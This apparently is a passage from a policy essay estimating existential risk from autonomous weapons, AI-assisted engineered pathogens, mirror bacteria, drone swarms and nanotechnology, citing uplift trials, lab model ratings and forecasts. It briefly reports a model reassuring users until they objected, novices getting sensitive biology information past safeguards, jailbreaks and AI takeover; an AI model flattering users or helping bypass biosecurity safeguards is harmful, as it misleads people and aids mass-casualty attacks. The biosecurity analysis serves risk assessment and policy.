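A recall system protects against a mass failure of autonomous weapons only if it doesn't depend on the software that failed. If a mass failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and an independent recall system fails one time in 100, the yearly chance of a failure that nobody can stop is one in a million. If the recall depends on the faulty software, it fails too, and the chance stays at 1 in 10,000. An army might choose to have no recall system, because an enemy could send a false recall order and disarm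 it during a battle.

A direct existential accident would probably need all three features, since people could manage a huge force if they could recall it, and a small force would wear out even if nobody could. For illustration, suppose there is a 2% chance that some country builds a force with all three features this century, a 1% chance that it then runs out of control by accident, and a 10% chance that the result is existential. Multiplying these gives 1 in 50,000, close to the middle estimate for accidents that lead to nuclear war with today's arsenals. The only evidence for these three numbers is the general tendency of complex systems to fail.

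A force that could mine, manufacture and defend itself against everyone who wanted to switch it off would also need a great deal of general intelligence. Safety would then depend mainly on the goals of the AI controlling it, so the danger would be better classed as AI takeover than as a weapons accident.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Any one of them can block a decision. In September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted the final report on three years of work, according to a UN transcript. Burkhalter, in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, reports that the members also agreed on a definition of the weapons and some basic principles.

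Supporters of a treaty hoped to begin formal negotiations at the convention's review conference in November. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a related resolution at the United Nations.

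The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", after which governments will decide whether it should be binding. Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats quoted by Stanciuc said the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

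Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on immediate negotiations. Both reactions are reasonable. Ninety-eight states now support a binding agreement or are open to one, and the experts have a deadline. But several of the countries most able to build large automated forces resisted, and two years is a long time while armies are putting the weapons into service.

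A treaty might reduce the risk of escalation less than its supporters hope. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and Aguirre would first prohibit small anti-personnel drones while generally allowing automated defences against missiles and other unmanned objects. Those priorities make sense for protecting civilians, but a ban limited to anti-personnel weapons would still allow weapons that target ships, radars or other drones, and a flash war could start between those.

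States could reduce that danger without a treaty by keeping armed autonomous patrols away from each other's forces, requiring a person's approval for the first shot in a crisis, and building recall systems that don't share software with the weapons. They could also agree in advance on how to report an accident and what evidence to hand over, so that the state that was hit doesn't have to rely on an apology alone. These measures would slow forces somewhat in battle, so governments will be most tempted to drop them during a crisis, when they are needed most.

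## Judge engineered pathogens made with AI help

A contagious pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent of disease) multiplies in every person it infects, whereas malfunctioning drones run out of fuel, ammunition and targets. If each case leads to two more, one infection becomes more than eight billion after 33 rounds, and starting with 1,000 infections shortens this by only about ten rounds. Real epidemics slow down long before that, because people become immune or avoid one another. Still, the harm a contagious pathogen can do hardly depends on how much of it the attacker has.

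### Why pathogens rank high

In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the career advice group 80,000 Hours worries most about bioweapons among the weapons that AI might help people create. It says that engineered diseases could be far more infectious and lethal than natural ones. Small groups might be able to make them, and the work would look much like ordinary medical research, while enriching uranium takes large plants that are hard to hide. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

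Forecasters have been less worried. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both superforecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

History partly supports the forecasters. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, and it turned to nerve gas. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but never used the weapons in a war. So far, the groups that wanted to cause mass death have lacked the skill, though AI could give it to more groups. States with the skill have held back, partly because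 an epidemic could spread to their own people.

The yearly rate of deliberate epidemics is roughly

attempts per year × chance that each attempt works × chance that defences fail to contain it

AI could raise the first two numbers by helping more people to try and to succeed. It could lower the third through faster detection, vaccines and treatments. It could also help experts design a pathogen worse than any nature has produced, which would mostly affect the second link of the chain, the chance that an epidemic is existential if it happens.

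### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI makes more people able to attack comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They used a harmless virus for tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and a random half could also use leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the biological safety filters switched off. Everyone first had safety training and a four-hour course on using LLMs, but no training in laboratory techniques.

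Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Results on partial progress looked better for AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it, and an analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task. However, the researchers devised that analysis after the trial, and its uncertainty range also includes no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

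*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a similar comparison from a smaller pilot at Los Alamos, with about ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions.

Many people took the larger trial as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But 31 of the 60 went on to use materials or a method that could not have worked, often after bad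 advice from a model. Of the 29 whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, whereas the original count would have given a rate of 21% (12 of 56).

Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find a larger effect. But the people who started with the wrong materials might have failed at the lab work anyway, and the 41% comes from people who had already shown better judgment.

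Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), calling inexperience a weak basis for security because the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills. The trial gives some reason to doubt this view, because 93% of the people without AI failed even though the laboratory, equipment and materials were free. A real attacker would have to obtain all of these without attracting attention. But the participants had only eight weeks, and an attacker could practise for years.

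Inexperience may also matter less as machines take over hands-on lab work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports that automated "cloud labs", where customers send instructions and robots run the experiments, are removing the need for years of training, and that they may enable fully automated research directed by AI within a decade. Safety would then depend on which experiments the labs refuse to run, because there might be no technician to notice a suspicious one.

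### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices far more with computer-based tasks than with hands-on lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

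*Novice Uplift?* reports that the fourfold gain was a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%, so even novices with AI usually got the answer wrong. The comparison with experts also favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people will get more out of them with practice. About 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information, despite the models' safeguards.

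The two studies are consistent if knowing what to do and being able to do it are separate obstacles. By mid-2025, AI had made it much easier to learn what to do but only slightly easier to do it. Neither study covers the people most likely to succeed, who already have some training in biology. Public trials of trained biologists using AI in the lab would be more informative, but none seems to exist.

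### What the laboratories say about their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, treats both models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same rating in July.

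Part of the evidence for the CB-1 rating is a virology troubleshooting test, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer planning tasks, above the company's warning level of 0.80. The company is less sure what these scores mean in practice, and says it applies the rating as a precaution.

The case against CB-2 rests mostly on human judgment. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that it gave numbers that turned out to be guesses, made errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and tended to reassure users until they objected. These faults protect mainly against novices, because users who already know the subject catch such errors.

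The successor, Mythos 5.2, also stayed below CB-2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but complains that the company hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for a model Anthropic had released earlier. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

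*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the September assessment, also accepts the conclusion. It objects that fewer than ten experts may have supplied the key judgments, only three of them on chemistry, and that no independent group checked the evidence on biology, although independent groups had done so for other risks. The objection will get stronger if models keep improving, because a few experts working slowly by hand could miss when the conclusion stops being true.

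OpenAI rates its models on a similar scale. According to TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the company's fast, lightweight models to get a "High" rating for biological and chemical capability. Abilities that recently called for special caution in the largest models are therefore spreading to ordinary ones.

There is also some evidence of attempted misuse, or something close to it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that Anthropic found worrying and blocked. Because these users were scientists, the cases are another reason to consider trained people as well as novices.

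### What experts expect

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, provides the most useful forecasts for the first link. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants thought AI wouldn't do this until after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

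The experts also estimated a yearly risk of 1.25% in a world where AI let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards), and if the law required DNA manufacturers to screen orders and customers. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

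In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, predicting 40%. Among those who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said the risk would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

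| Forecast | Risk per year | By 2100, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2025, baseline | 0.3% | 20% |
| If AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 67% |
| If AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 1.25% | 61% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 26% |
| Second survey, after the trial's results | 0.2% | 14% |
| If AI raises laboratory success fivefold | 0.7% | 41% |

AI passing the virology test is not enough reason to adopt 1.5%. Models had already matched the virologists when Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. This second panel consisted of different people, and the event they were asked about also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion, but the likelier explanation for the lower figure is that the earlier panel had put too much weight on a written test. The second panel also disagreed widely. A quarter of its members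 gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave at least 200 times as much, 1% or more.

Both surveys count accidents as well as attacks. The influenza epidemic of 1977 killed roughly 700,000 people. The virus was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so it may have come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. One such epidemic in 80 years would mean a rate of 1.25% a year, four times the experts' baseline. But its origin is uncertain and laboratories have improved since, so the 1977 case is more a reason to distrust very low estimates than to adopt 1.25%.

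A reasonable middle estimate for the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is 0.5% a year, with a range of 0.2% to 1.5%. The middle estimate is higher than the latest forecasts because today's models are much better than those in the trial. It is lower than 0.7% because nobody has yet shown a fivefold gain in the laboratory.

### How many would survive

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than an existential catastrophe. COVID-19 probably killed more than 15 million people, about 1 in 500, and the 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million, or nearly 3% of humanity, but neither came close to ending civilisation.

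Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, as RAND's study of AI extinction scenarios also notes. And no disease would infect everyone. For a population N, if a share a catches the disease and a share f of those infected die, the number of survivors is

N × [(1 − a) + a × (1 − f)]

The table takes N as eight billion and f as 99.99%, far deadlier than any pandemic in history.

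| Share of people infected | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 100% | 800,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.8 million |
| 99% | 81 million |
| 95% | 401 million |

At this level of lethality, nearly all survivors are people who were never infected. Making the disease deadlier would hardly raise the death toll unless it also infected more people.

Isolation has worked before. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa turned ships away, and the territory had no influenza deaths. Nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people. Several Pacific island states also kept COVID-19 out for well over a year. A disease noticed late might reach some islands before they closed their ports, but to cause human extinction it would have to reach nearly all of them, along with ships at sea, polar stations and remote tribes.

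An attacker determined to kill everyone could release the disease again, or release several diseases. If 1,000 isolated groups remained and each further release reached half of those still untouched, it would take about ten more releases to leave a single untouched group. The attacker would also need ships or aircraft to reach these groups after ports, fuel supplies and power stations had stopped working. Very few people have ever wanted human extinction, and those few would face the epidemic themselves. An AI system that didn't depend on people could be more persistent, but that catastrophe would count as AI takeover.

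Survivors who had escaped infection would still be vulnerable. If the disease persisted in animals, they might have to stay isolated for years, and some small groups would die out for lack of food, medicine or partners from outside. If the 800,000 survivors in the worst row were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have only one, so many could die alone before finding anyone else.

Fear of infection could also cause deaths among people the disease would not have killed. If power workers, drivers and water engineers stayed home, cities would soon run short of clean water and food. A pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity could therefore lead to many more deaths from hunger and disorder.

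Recovery would otherwise be easier than after a nuclear winter, because the climate would be normal and farmland, tools, libraries and seed stores would be intact. With millions of survivors and many centuries to rebuild, permanent collapse would be unlikely unless the disease kept returning or another disaster struck.

The estimate below splits the second link into the chance that a human-caused epidemic grows until it kills most of humanity and the chance that humanity then dies out or never recovers. The last row combines the yearly existential risk over the 74 years to 2100.

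| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, per year | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance that it kills most of humanity | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that this is existential | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Existential risk by 2100 | 1 in 680,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 46 |

The surveys support the top row, but the second and third rows are judgments. The second is more disputable, because no epidemic has ever killed most of humanity and the only reason to go as high as 2% is that people might design one that would. A model that crossed CB-2 would matter most for this second row. Letting ten times as many amateurs make known viruses could multiply the figure in the top row, but known viruses don't kill most of humanity, so nearly all the additional epidemics would be survivable. Helping one expert team develop something much worse could add more existential risk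 than helping all the amateurs.

### Mirror bacteria

Isolation would be a much weaker defence against an organism that lived in soil and water and attacked crops as well as people. Scientists fear that mirror bacteria could do this. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known living things use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

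In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. Their argument has three steps:

1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so the defences of people, animals and plants might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria.
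2. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them either.
3. Mirror bacteria could therefore spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species, and nobody would be able to remove them.

The third step makes this case different from other pandemics. Wind, birds and ocean currents could still carry the pathogen to an island that had closed its ports, and a group that avoided infection might lose its crops. As with a hugely expanded nuclear arsenal, the harm could reach all the separate groups whose survival normally makes extinction unlikely.

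The main doubt is whether mirror bacteria could grow outside a laboratory, because much of ordinary bacteria's food would have the wrong form for them. The scientists reply that some nutrients have no mirror form and that a few kinds of bacteria can live on these alone. Nobody can settle the matter by building the organism, so the evidence has to come from calculation and from experiments on separate mirror molecules, which are harmless because they can't reproduce. The danger would develop more slowly than an influenza pandemic, leaving some time to protect people and food.

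In 2024 the scientists thought that making mirror bacteria would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. Conferences in Paris and Manchester discussed the question in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. These recommendations aren't binding, but they came before any company or army had much to gain from mirror bacteria, which makes restraint far easier than it was for nuclear weapons. Research on mirror molecules for medicines can continue, but it also brings scientists closer to making a whole mirror cell, and governments will have to decide at what point to stop it.

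AI could shorten the decade. 80,000 Hours notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone makes viable mirror bacteria by 2100, a 20% chance that they then escape or someone releases them, a 20% chance that they spread as the scientists fear, and a 10% chance that the result is an existential catastrophe. The product is 1 in 2,500, about the same as the middle estimate for every other engineered pathogen combined. These numbers are guesses, but the last probability, 10%, is a hundred times the 0.1% that the middle column implies for an ordinary human-caused epidemic. Even a small chance of such an organism therefore deserves attention, and a ban that scientists respected would remove most of the danger while giving up little.

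### Stopping an attack before it starts

Manufacturers who make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. This screening works whichever AI model the customer used. But an attacker needs only one manufacturer that doesn't screen, and Gounder points to gaps in American rules on screening. AI might also learn to disguise orders. When Anthropic tested this, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one target out of ten, though the company doubts it can infer much about real orders from its scoring.

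AI companies have added safeguards of their own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. The public version has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for a version with fewer restrictions. This could give defenders an advantage if the vetting works. But filters also block doctors and students. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports cutting the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the questions no longer diverted were presumably harmless, but a filter that stops fewer harmless questions might also miss more dangerous ones.

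Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can retrain it to drop the safeguards, so no filter protects it. The experts assumed that developers would keep the weights of leading models private when they gave their encouraging 0.4% estimate. Developers do publish capable models, so current safeguards probably achieve less than the survey suggests.

Controls on information and materials also do little against governments, which have their own scientists and can make their own DNA. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on an analysis that proposes nine layers of defence for this reason. A lone attacker may fail without information or materials, but states mostly have to be deterred. Deterrence requires the victim to find out who was responsible, but an epidemic can look natural for months. Good defences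 would also help deter states, which have less reason to build a weapon that would achieve little.

### Containing an outbreak

If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak 15 days sooner means facing one thirty-second as many cases. Laboratories can search sewage or samples from travellers for genetic material from unfamiliar microbes, without knowing in advance what to look for. AI could help pick out a growing threat from millions of harmless sequences.

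Masks and cleaner air can stop a disease before there is a vaccine. Let R₀ be the number of people each case would infect without precautions, m the share of transmission that masks prevent, and v the share of the rest that ventilation, filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light prevent. Each case then infects

R = R₀ × (1 − m) × (1 − v)

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. If R₀ is 6 and masks and air treatment each prevent 60% of transmission, R is 6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.96, and the outbreak slowly dies out. Either measure alone would leave R at 2.4. These measures don't depend on knowing the pathogen, so it is hard to design one that evades them, but they do little against diseases that spread by touch, insects or food.

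The equipment has to exist before an outbreak. At modest cost, a government could stockpile reusable respirators for the people who run power, water, food and hospitals. Protecting these workers would also prevent many of the deaths from social breakdown, even if the disease kept spreading among everyone else.

### Attack or defence?

AI may favour attackers for a while because they can act on new knowledge sooner. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, and AI shortens them much less than it shortens design. An attacker doesn't need to run safety trials or persuade billions of people to accept a product.

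Defenders have far more money, scientists and computing power than attackers, and can work in the open. AI already helps them. In one of Anthropic's exercises, small teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the AI model. But the same result means AI can partly replace specialists, which would also help attackers.

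In the long run, physical defences should matter more than the contest between designing pathogens and designing countermeasures. A building that cleans its air protects the people inside against new pathogens as well as existing ones, and robots could make installing such systems much cheaper. If most countries did this, the chance that an airborne epidemic kills most of humanity would fall however skilled attackers became. The greatest danger would then come in the years after AI can design new pathogens but before these defences are widespread, which would make much of the risk a transition risk. Governments can shorten that period by keeping the most dangerous abilities from the public for longer and by starting to build the defences now. Mirror bacteria are the exception, because clean indoor air would not protect crops or soil.

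## Allow for weapons that do not exist yet

Mirror bacteria are one weapon that nobody has made, and future research may turn up others that nobody has imagined. A planner in 1925 who listed every existing weapon would have missed the atomic bomb, which was 20 years away. Leaving unknown weapons out of the comparison gives them a probability of zero, so even a rough estimate is better than none. That estimate depends on how fast technology advances, how many people can get the new weapons, and how soon defences follow.

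### A century of technology in ten years

In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argued that AI could bring a hundred years of technological progress within ten. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will come to do as much useful research thinking as all human researchers combined, probably within two decades.
2. Their total effort will keep growing very fast after that.
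3. More research effort brings faster progress, though with diminishing returns.
4. Shortages of experiments, equipment and physical labour will not cancel the gain.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Forethought estimates that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025, because the efficiency of running a model of a given ability rose tenfold each year while the computing power available for running models grew 2.5-fold. In its conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, which still multiplies the effort by about ten million in a decade.

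To turn effort into progress, Forethought uses a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling S raises the growth rate by only 68%. The exponent −2.4 reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If research effort grows at 4% a year, technology growth settles at 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would need to jump about 22-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of about 620-fold. The increase in the conservative scenario is far larger, and Forethought calculates that this scenario would bring more than three centuries of progress.

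Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the first two premises. Forethought assumed that AI's time horizon was doubling every seven months, and METR has since estimated a doubling time closer to four months. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But these measurements cover software and AI research, so we can infer little from them about laboratories and factories.

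Such speed would be dangerous partly because people would not think any faster. If the events of the century after 1925 had happened in ten years, the Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926 and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

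### Experiments and factories

Thinking is only part of research. Someone also has to run the experiments, and some of them can't be hurried. Forethought allows for this by splitting research effort into cognitive effort, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending. If P doesn't grow, C must grow about 10,000-fold instead of 620-fold to deliver a century of progress in a decade. That is still a thousand times less than the conservative scenario provides.

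This formula unrealistically assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If a material takes two years to show whether it corrodes, a million more researchers can't find out any sooner. Forethought also considers a more pessimistic model, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel. Under this model, the growth rate of technology rises from 1.5% a year at the start of the decade to about 20% by the end. Averaged over the decade, that comes to roughly 70 years of progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Forethought concedes that the case for a full century of progress is then no longer clear.

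Forethought replies that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could raise the average even if other fields lagged. It adds that researchers could reuse old data, simulate what they now test, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments. Robots could eventually run those experiments.

The point about averages is weak for weapons. A century of progress in mathematics doesn't produce a new explosive or a better battery, so the relevant pace is that of chemistry, biology, materials and robotics. The other replies are better, but the 2026 evidence from biology is a reason for caution. AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based problems, but the trial in a real laboratory found no clear benefit. Automated laboratories may close that gap. Until they do, a decade of AI-driven research, starting when AI matches human researchers,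 might plausibly bring anywhere from a few decades to a century of progress in weapons.

### When a drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Drone swarms need the least new science of any weapon considered here. The drones in a swarm share information and adjust to one another without a person directing each one. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) distinguishes swarms from drones that attack in large numbers under human direction. According to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*, the US military tested a swarm of 103 small drones in January 2017, and Israel became the first state to use a swarm in combat in May 2021.

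The US government alone has used 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction". Kallenborn therefore asks what sets nuclear, biological and chemical weapons apart from ordinary ones, and tests swarms against three answers:

- Scale of harm. Swarms pass, because an army can keep adding drones until the swarm crosses any threshold.
- Harm to civilians. Armed swarms that choose their own targets pass, because current software can't reliably tell a rifle from a rake, or a soldier from a farmer with a gun. Swarms whose targets people choose do not.
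- Unusual ways of killing, such as disease or radiation. Swarms fail, because they carry ordinary bombs and guns.

Kallenborn concludes that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction and other swarms are not. Autonomy also makes larger attacks possible, since nobody could supply a separate operator for each of 100,000 attack drones.

Under the test about civilians, better software would make a swarm less of a weapon of mass destruction. Yet a swarm that could accurately pick out members of one ethnic group would be a terrible weapon, and Kallenborn himself warns that swarms might appeal to genocidal governments for this reason. The ratio of victims to attackers is a simpler test, and under it a large autonomous swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction however well it recognises its targets.

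In *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a talk for START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, Kallenborn compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear weapons. The comparison seems about right because none of these multiplies after the attack, so the harm stays roughly proportional to the number of weapons.

There is little evidence from combat. In January 2018, 13 homemade drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all, while the group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an expensive missile launcher. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation. In one simulation, eight drones could overwhelm an American destroyer's defences and hit it about four times, although electronic jamming would reduce the number of hits.

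### One drone for every person

Forethought claims that a lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, but it miscalculates the volume of a 4 × 4 × 2 centimetre space as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. With the correction, a hangar measuring 76 × 180 × 19 metres holds about 8.1 billion drones rather than the intended ten billion. That is still about one per person if the drones are packed without gaps, though storing them is the easiest part of such an attack.

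Range is a much harder problem. A small drone has room for only a small battery, and the agile insect-sized robot that Forethought cites drew its power from an external source. If future versions could fly at five metres a second for ten minutes, they would travel three kilometres. Covering all inhabited land would then require about 4.6 million release points, while covering only urban land would require nearly 70,000 and miss a large part of humanity. Drones could recharge on the way, possibly from power lines, as Kallenborn mentions, but people can switch those off. Wind would also be an obstacle for such light drones.

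An attacker would also have to make the drones. The world produces about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, so making 8.1 billion drones at that rate would take nearly seven years. Forethought says an attacker could build the drones "quickly and secretively", but the industry needed to make them would be much harder to hide than a hangar. Automation could change this. If robot-run factories made ten million drones in their first year and doubled their output every year, their total output would pass eight billion in the tenth year.

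Most people could also take shelter. A drone the size of a beetle can't open a door or break a window, and a wire screen would stop it. Kallenborn lists nets, guns, microwaves, lasers and other drones as possible defences, and cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market in some form. Many of them target larger drones and would do little against millions of tiny ones. Jamming also works poorly against drones that need no radio link. Forethought is probably right that attacking with drones is currently cheaper than defending against them, but that comparison applies more to military targets than to people sheltering indoors.

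These obstacles multiply:

deaths = drones × share released within range × share that get past shelter and defences × chance that each one kills a different person

If the three fractions are 50%, 20% and 50%, then 8.1 billion drones kill about 400 million people, or 5% of humanity. That would be more deaths than in any war in history, but the survivors would have a normal climate and intact farms, and they would have good reason to fit screens against drones. A swarm attack is therefore less likely to be existential than a full nuclear exchange, for which the middle estimate was 1 in 500. Swarms matter more for existential risk if a government or an AI system keeps making them to hold on to power.

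### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place, so that every atom went where the designer wanted it. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in detail in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In the strongest version of the idea, a machine could use cheap raw materials to make almost any stable structure, including computer chips, medicines and copies of itself. It could also make weapons, and Forethought mentions non-biological viruses as one possibility.

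Molecular machines are so small that they would have to build enormous numbers of copies of themselves before they could make anything useful. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, and a single machine placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to assemble it. A weapon that copied itself outdoors would have the feature that makes pathogens so dangerous.

Bacteria show that self-copying molecular machines can exist. Ribosomes, the machines in cells that make proteins, join small molecules in the order set by genetic instructions. A bacterium uses them to build a complete copy of itself, and one species reportedly does so in less than ten minutes. But ribosomes join ready-made building blocks rather than placing individual atoms, they work in water, and their products are soft. They also get roughly one building block in several thousand wrong. Bacteria therefore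 don't show that a machine could print diamond, steel or nearly anything else.

Many chemists doubt the stronger versions. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He argued in 2001 that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and that there isn't enough room around it for the "fingers" needed to control them all. He also argued that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied that his designs would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes do, without using such fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes depend on water, and that this rules out many of the materials Drexler hoped to make.

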